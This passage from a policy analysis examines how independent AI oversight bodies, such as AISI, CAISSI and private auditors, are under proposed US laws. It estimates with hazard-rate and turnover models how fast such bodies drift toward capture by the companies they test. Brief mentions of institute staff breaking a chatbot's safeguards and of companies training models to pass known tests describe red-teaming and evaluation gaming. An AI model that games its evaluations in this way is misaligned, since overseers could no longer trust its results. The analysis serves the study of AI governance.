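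In October, Anthropic circulated a rival to the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim (2026) called much weaker in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Dropping the licence requirement would remove the best protection in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress adopted the change, it would be an unusually clear case of a company helping to write its own overseer's rules, though proving capture would still require evidence that the public was worse off.

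### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the testing centre's budget

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would also rely on private verifiers. Requiring approval makes a verifier's independence more important, because an unfavourable report could delay a product worth billions of dollars. The company would gain more from finding a lenient verifier, and a verifier would find it harder to give a regular customer a bad report.

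The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would use government evaluators instead. They would work inside the companies and test models before any use, including internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release.

SAFE AI has the best-supported protections against industry influence. Companies could not choose their evaluators, take their fees elsewhere or refuse access. But evaluators who work inside a company would need to rotate, or have colleagues outside it review their conclusions. The draft does less to prevent political control, because it lets a politician block a release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

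Government testing may also be more practical than the bills' reliance on private verifiers suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. But the government would need enough staff, and CAISSI is too small.

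A separate draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would establish the centre in law within the Commerce Department, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. ArcaMax reports that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times the current budget, plus any fees from licensing private verifiers. The bill would also let the centre pay critical technical experts more.

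But the centre's powers would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, and companies or politicians unhappy with its findings could lobby against renewal. Better pay would help the centre keep its experts, but few people are likely to leave a secure job for an agency that may close in three years. A longer term, with a review that did not automatically end the centre's powers, would offer more protection.

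### Access and publication

American testers still rely on agreements with the companies. In May 2026 the government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, based on ones reached under President Biden, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The executive order that followed in June only encourages developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

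A legal duty to submit models may not help much if the testers can't finish in time. OpenAI has proposed compulsory testing by the American centre before release, but the centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on the centre's capacity.

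Suppose five companies each release a model every two months and a thorough test takes 30 days. The centre would have to run 30 tests a year, with two or three under way at any time. If it had staff for only one at a time, most models would reach the public before it finished testing them. Politicians could weaken the requirement by cutting the centre's budget, without changing the law.

Publication has even less protection. In August the White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish its rules for voluntary model reviews (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). AISI can publish its findings, but no law requires it to, so withholding a report would not break its rules.

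Illinois went further than Congress in 2026 by passing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results. According to the Transparency Coalition, which contributed to the Illinois bill's wording, California has created a register of AI auditors, banned unregistered ones and begun a process to set standards for them. Virginia is studying a licensing system.

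A register is useful mainly because the state can remove bad auditors from it, but companies can still choose the most lenient auditor listed. A duty to publish reports may help, since outsiders could compare several auditors' reports on similar models and notice which auditors never find problems. No study of other industries has isolated that effect, so the argument for publication relies on this reasoning and on how easily the White House could restrict CAISSI's reports.

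### Proposals for a separate regulator or standards body

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for a statutory AI regulator separate from AISI. The separation could let AISI's researchers keep cooperating with the companies while the regulator imposed penalties. The regulator would also be able to act on AISI's findings, and the ability to act on findings mattered in Gujarat.

However, a new regulator would do little for AISI's independence unless the law also gave AISI a right to test models. If AISI still needed the companies' permission, they could block the tests on which the regulator relied. Ministers could also control both bodies if they appointed their heads and set their budgets, much as American presidents kept control of nuclear safety regulation after Congress separated it from the promotion of nuclear power.

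Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body instead. It could pay for expertise that governments struggle to afford. Its independence would depend on whether membership was compulsory, who appointed its board and who assigned its testers. It would have the main advantages of a levy if companies had to pay regardless of its findings and outsiders appointed the board, but if the companies ran it and could leave, it would have little more protection than an auditor hired under the White House accord.

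## How fast should AI oversight bodies be expected to drift?

The government bodies that test AI models are about three years old, too young for their own records to show how fast they drift. Any estimate has to come from the records of older overseers. Those records give three kinds of rate: how often official inquiries find that a regulator favours its industry, how quickly overseers replace their staff, and how much inspections change when the same inspector keeps coming back. The calculations below are new, and simple enough to redo with different assumptions.

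### How often do inquiries find that a regulator favours industry?

The list below contains seven aviation, nuclear and financial regulators created since 1950. The period for each regulator runs from its creation until an official inquiry first concluded that it generally favoured the industry. If no inquiry concluded this, the period ends when the regulator closed or in December 2026. Findings about a single decision, such as the delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse, don't count.

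| Regulator | Created | Count stops at | Years | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 1958 | Inspector general's audit, 2008 | 50 | Yes |
| NRC | 1975 | House subcommittee report, 1987 | 13 | Yes |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | 1989 | Abolition, 2011 | 22 | No |
| NISA (Japan) | 2001 | Diet commission's report, 2012 | 11 | Yes |
| PCAOB | 2002 | Still operating | 24 | No |
| NRA (Japan) | 2012 | Still operating | 14 | No |
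| European Central Bank, as bank supervisor | 2014 | Still operating | 12 | No |

Let d be the number of findings and T the total number of years. Here d is 3 and T is 146, so the hazard rate, d/T, is about 2.1% a year. If that rate is constant, the time by which half of such regulators will have had a finding against them is

ln 2 ÷ (d/T) = 0.693 ÷ 0.021 ≈ 34 years

Chance could easily have produced one or six findings instead of three. The exact 95% Poisson interval, the standard way to allow for this with rare events, is 0.62 to 8.77 expected findings. Dividing by 146 years gives a hazard rate of 0.4% to 6% a year, and a median time to a finding of 12 to 164 years.

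The list's worst defect is that whoever chose its seven regulators knew how they had turned out, and the interval doesn't account for this. All seven have well-known histories, and some are well known because something went wrong. Adding ten obscure regulators with 25 clean years each would raise the median to about 91 years.

Including only the three regulators with findings would make the estimate too low. It would count 74 years instead of 146 and give a median of 17 years, half the original answer. Simply taking the middle of the three ages at failure would give 13 years.

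The NRC's entry depends heavily on what counts as a finding. In December 1987 a House subcommittee reported that the NRC had acted as the nuclear industry's advocate rather than its regulator. It said, for example, that the NRC had left the industry to police drug use among plant workers. But the subcommittee adopted the report by three votes to two, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*. The NRC's chairman pointed out that nine of the country's 108 licensed plants were shut for safety deficiencies at the time, and an industry lobbyist complained that the agency made life harder for utilities. The Diet commission's finding against NISA is much firmer. It came after 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

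Without the party-line vote, the NRC would have no general finding against it in 52 years. But a critic could start from the Kemeny Commission's 1979 complaint that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience first, and could also treat the Office of Thrift Supervision as a failure. The table shows how these choices affect the result.

| Version of the calculation | Findings (d) | Years (T) | Median, in years |
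|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 3 | 146 | 34 |
| Ten more regulators, each with 25 clean years | 3 | 396 | 91 |
| Only regulators with a finding | 3 | 74 | 17 |
| No finding against the NRC | 2 | 185 | 64 |
| NRC finding in 1979, thrift office counted as a failure | 4 | 138 | 24 |
| Findings come five years late | 3 | 111 | 26 |
| Findings come ten years late | 3 | 76 | 18 |

The last two rows allow for the delay between the start of a problem and its discovery. A whistleblower raised concerns about the FAA's oversight of Southwest in 2003, five years before the audit. NISA accepted the delay to TEPCO's earthquake report three years before the Diet commission published its conclusions. If discovery takes five years, a regulator that went wrong in 2023 would still look clean today, so the last five years of every record provide no evidence about when problems begin. Removing them cuts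 T to 111. With a ten-year delay, NISA would have gone wrong in its first year or so, which is close to what Kurokawa and Ninomiya believe happened.

All of these versions assume that the risk stays constant as a regulator ages, but some other risks that agencies face change with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of termination rose at first, peaked about five years after creation and then fell. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians need time to learn whether a new agency is failing or defying them before they go to the trouble of closing it.

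Capture could also be more common in a regulator's early years, in which case the FAA's long record would make young regulators look safer than they are. As a crude check, the regulators on the list had two findings in a combined 95 years during their first 15 years of existence, or 2.1% a year, and one in a combined 51 years afterwards, or 2.0%. The rates are almost identical, but with so few findings, the check could miss a large difference.

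It is also not obvious when an agency's life begins. Counting the NRC's life from 1946, to include the Atomic Energy Commission's years, would raise the overall median from 34 years to 40.

### How quickly can new staff change an institute?

An overseer can also change because different people work there. Suppose it replaces a share q of its staff each year, and a fixed share of its recruits have industry ties, such as a previous job at an AI company. If people with and without ties are equally likely to leave, the share of all staff with ties moves steadily toward the share among recruits. Let s₀ be the share at the start, s* the share among recruits and t the number of years. Then

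s(t) = s* + (s₀ − s*)e^(−qt)

and the gap between the present share and the eventual one halves every ln 2/q years. Take an institute where 30% of staff have industry ties but 60% of recruits do. When half of the gap has closed, 45% of staff will have them. At a replacement rate of 7% a year this takes about ten years, and at 25% it takes 2.8.

No one has published a turnover rate for AISI or CAISI, but comparable organisations have figures. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* gives an earlier rate for the NRC. DSIT, the British department that contains AISI, publishes its own rate in its annual accounts. The bank figure comes from Lucca and colleagues' data on people who joined US regulators around 2008. *40% of DExEU staff leave in a year* (Johnstone, 2020) reports the highest figure, for the UK's short-lived Department for Exiting the European Union.

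| Organisation | Staff leaving each year | Years for half the gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | 7.4% | 9.4 |
| AISI's parent department, 2025–26 | 12.8% | 5.4 |
| US bank regulators, recruits of about 2008 | about 14% | 5 |
| Department for Exiting the European Union, 2019 | up to 40% | 1.7 |

AISI probably loses staff faster than the rest of its department. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000. If the average stay is four years, AISI replaces about 25% of its staff a year, and half of any gap closes in under three years. If the average stay is two and a half years, AISI replaces staff at the same rate as the Brexit department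 did.

Not everyone who leaves goes to industry. The British department lost 12.8% of its staff, but only 6.3% left the civil service altogether. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had come from Google DeepMind, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving after about two years to start a non-profit research group. The department's exit rules are unlikely to slow leavers much. In 2025–26, DSIT approved all 33 applications from leavers to take outside jobs, 12 of them with conditions.

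The formula also assumes that new hires replace the staff who leave, but agencies don't always fill vacancies. The NRC lost over 400 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025 and hired only 63, according to Greenwald (2026), who heads a group that supports nuclear energy. Treating the departures as replacements would give a rate of 14%, but newcomers made up less than 3% of the staff at the end of the year. The NRC did lose a great deal of experience, since many of those who left were senior staff with more than a decade at the agency.

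Growth has the opposite effect. When an institute doubles in size, half its staff will be new even if nobody leaves. If Congress gives CAISSI the tenfold budget increase proposed in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the centre could change more in one year of rapid hiring than in five years of ordinary departures.

It isn't clear which way turnover would shift the mix of staff. The AI Security Institute reports that its technical staff came from industry, universities and non-profits, but not how many came from each. Its founders relied heavily on people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so later recruits may have weaker ties to the companies than the people they replace. In that case, turnover would make the institute more independent.

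Job histories also leave out some financial ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in those companies. An academic who has never worked for Anthropic but invested in it early may have more to lose from a damaging report than a former employee who has sold all their shares.

The formula therefore gives a limit only on how fast the staff can change through replacement. It does not show that people with industry ties make lenient decisions, and existing staff can change their outlook without anyone leaving. They may also become more independent. Irving wrote that when he left DeepMind he had underrated research done outside the companies because he had his "AI lab blinders on". That is one person's account of himself, but it fits the evidence from the SEC, where reviewers' sympathy for their former employers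 faded with time.

### What happens when the same testers keep coming back?

AI evaluators see the same companies far more often than most inspectors do, so a small change at each visit could add up quickly. In the study of FDA investigators, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first. Suppose that every further visit raised the risk by another 21%. The risk after n visits, compared with the first, would be

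1.21^(n − 1)

and would double after another 3.6 visits. The FDA normally inspects a plant about every two years, so this would take an investigator about seven years. A tester who received a new model from the same company every two months would get there in seven months.

The gap between seven months and seven years comes entirely from whether we assume that inspectors soften with each visit or with each year they know a firm. Nobody has tested which assumption is right. Softening with each visit looks implausible if it continues for long, because the formula implies that after two years of testing every two months, inspectors would be almost ten times as likely to miss a problem as at the start. But friendships and habits depend partly on how often people meet, so softening probably doesn't depend on calendar time alone either.

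The data include too few repeat visits to support a projection that far ahead. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* covers 4,767 inspections, of which only 33 were an investigator's sixth or later visit to the same plant. AISI has already tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT. If these came in equal numbers from five companies, the institute has tested at least six models from each, although different people may have run the tests.

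Other inspectors change less. In Short and colleagues' study of supplier factories, teams with a returning auditor reported only 4% fewer violations than teams without one. Even if that drop recurred at every visit, which the study doesn't show, it would take 17 more visits for reported violations to halve, or nearly three years for our AI tester.

Restaurant inspections in Florida suggest that much of the change may not be capture. *A Tale of Repetition* examined inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones, or 13% to 18% more after allowing for differences in what individual inspectors look for. The study ruled out capture. Restaurants had learned what their usual inspector cared about and fixed those things, and inspectors paid closer attention on their first visit.

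AI companies can learn in the same way. A company that has been through an institute's tests six times knows roughly what they measure, and may train its next model to do well on them without making it much safer. The published results would then improve every year even though the testers remained honest. The institute could address this by changing the tests, but not by sending different testers to run the same ones.

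There are other reasons to doubt that the FDA's figures apply to AI testing. FDA investigators often work alone, while AI evaluators usually work in teams. Some AI tests are also automated, such as sending a model thousands of hostile prompts, so friendships with the developer's staff have less chance to affect the results. And a new model usually differs from the last one more than a factory changes between inspections, so testers have less reason to assume they know what they will find.

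AISI's results show no obvious softening so far. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the institute, then two and a half years old, had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its staff had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But companies usually welcome reports of flaws they can fix, so these findings are weak evidence of independence.

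### Do these rates fit AI bodies?

All three rates describe overseers that lose independence they once had, but some AI oversight bodies may never have had it. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations usually happen because a company has agreed to them or paid for them, and the company controls the terms either way. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators can learn about a model and given them very little time. An evaluator that accepts such terms from the start was never independent, so these rates don't describe it.

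This objection is a strong one, and the hazard calculation needs changing to deal with it. Let p be the share of bodies that already lean toward the companies when they open, and h the yearly hazard rate for the rest. After t years, the share without actual independence from the companies is

p + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−ht))

If p is zero, this is the ordinary hazard calculation. If p is half or more, the median time to losing independence is zero, whatever the hazard rate. A body counts as lacking independence from the start only if its decisions are softer than they would otherwise have been. Needing a company's permission is not enough. Apollo Research, for example, needed Anthropic's cooperation and still advised against releasing Anthropic's model.

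A different objection is that companies have little reason to capture a body that can't punish them. AISI has no regulatory power and, according to The New York Times, does not learn how companies train their leading models. In the simplified version of Martimort's model, the firm gains less from such an overseer's silence, so it can credibly promise less in return.

But there is still some gain, because a bad report can attract attention. Security experts widely cited AISI's findings on Anthropic's Mythos model, which the institute published six days after the company announced the model. The gain would grow suddenly if Congress made a model's release depend on a verifier's approval, as the MONITOR Act would. A low rate of drift among today's advisory bodies would then be a poor guide to future drift.

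A simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) offers weak support for the view that little is at stake, since it suggests that a captured evaluator may not change companies' spending very much. The simulated evaluator's income depended on the AI companies it assessed. In runs that used language models, the companies' average allocation to safety fell by only 0.011. One simulated company, Apex, gained 0.081 in market share while its own safety allocation fell by 0.022. The simulation doesn't show how real companies would behave or how fast oversight bodies lose their independence.

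Most causes of capture don't speed up when AI development does, so fast development doesn't imply that overseers will be captured quickly. Staff leave when their contracts end or a better job comes up, and legislatures set budgets once a year. Only the number of contacts between companies and their overseers rises directly with the number of models.

Fast progress can still make an overseer more dependent on the companies' explanations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AISI's staff have to evaluate systems that may be better than they are at important tasks. If that gap widens, the testers will have to accept more claims they can't check each year, even if the same people work there and nobody has tried to influence them. This loss of skill would not itself be capture, but it would make capture easier.

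Political control needs a separate estimate because it can happen within days. The White House removed CAISSI's director after four days, and AISI's remit changed twice in its first 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. AISI had its first clear case of political control 15 months after its founding, if the mild change of focus in February 2025 counts, and CAISSI had its first after 19 months. The EU AI Office has gone about 2.8 years without one, if the American objections to its draft code count only as an attempt. The same hazard calculation, with two events in a combined 5.6 years, gives a rate of 36% a year and a median of about two years. The 95% interval for the median runs from six months to 16 years, but even its upper end is less than half the 34-year median for findings of industry favouritism.

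Closure is the most extreme kind of political control. In 1995 Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on the effects of new technology. Carpenter and Lewis report that Republican leaders said the closure would save money, but many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care. In their study of US agencies, the risk of termination peaked at age five, which CAISI will reach in November 2028.

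### The estimate

This section estimates the time by which half of AI oversight bodies would lack actual independence from the companies they test, under roughly the present rules. It leaves out political control. It doesn't require proof that a company set out to influence anyone, so it covers more than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

This estimate starts from the hazard rate of 2.7% a year in the version where findings come five years late. AI bodies probably drift faster than that. They deal with only a few companies, most of them need permission to test a model, and they see the same companies several times a year. AISI's parent department also replaces its staff almost twice as fast as the NRC used to. On the other hand, most of the bodies have no power to punish anyone, and the government ones don't depend on company fees. Doubling the rate to 5.4% a year seems reasonable,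 but no study supports that exact figure.

The central assumption is that 20% of bodies lean toward the companies from the start, which is also a judgment. The table shows the median time, in years from a body's founding, under this and other assumptions.

| Hazard rate | None lean toward companies at the start | 20% do | 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as older regulators (2.7%) | 26 | 17 | 7 |
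| Twice as high (5.4%) | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Four times as high (10.8%) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The central estimate is therefore nine years, or late 2032 for a body founded in November 2023. A reasonable range is 4 to 20 years, with about 70% confidence that it contains the true median. That confidence level is also a judgment, because the Poisson interval accounts only for random variation in the count, not for uncertainty in the other assumptions.

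The estimate is an average over very different bodies. An auditor that a company chooses, pays and can replace belongs near the fast end of the range or beyond it. The EU AI Office has public funding and a legal right to test models, so it belongs near the slow end for loss of independence from industry. AISI is between them because companies don't fund it but can refuse it access.

On the central assumptions, about a third of the bodies founded in late 2023 would already lack actual independence from the companies. No event in the public record meets the full test for capture, but this is not yet much reassurance. If discovery takes five years, a three-year record should contain few findings even if the problem is common.

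The estimate is most sensitive to the assumed share of bodies that lean toward the companies from the start. With the hazard rate held at 5.4%, raising that share from zero to 40% cuts the median from 13 years to three.
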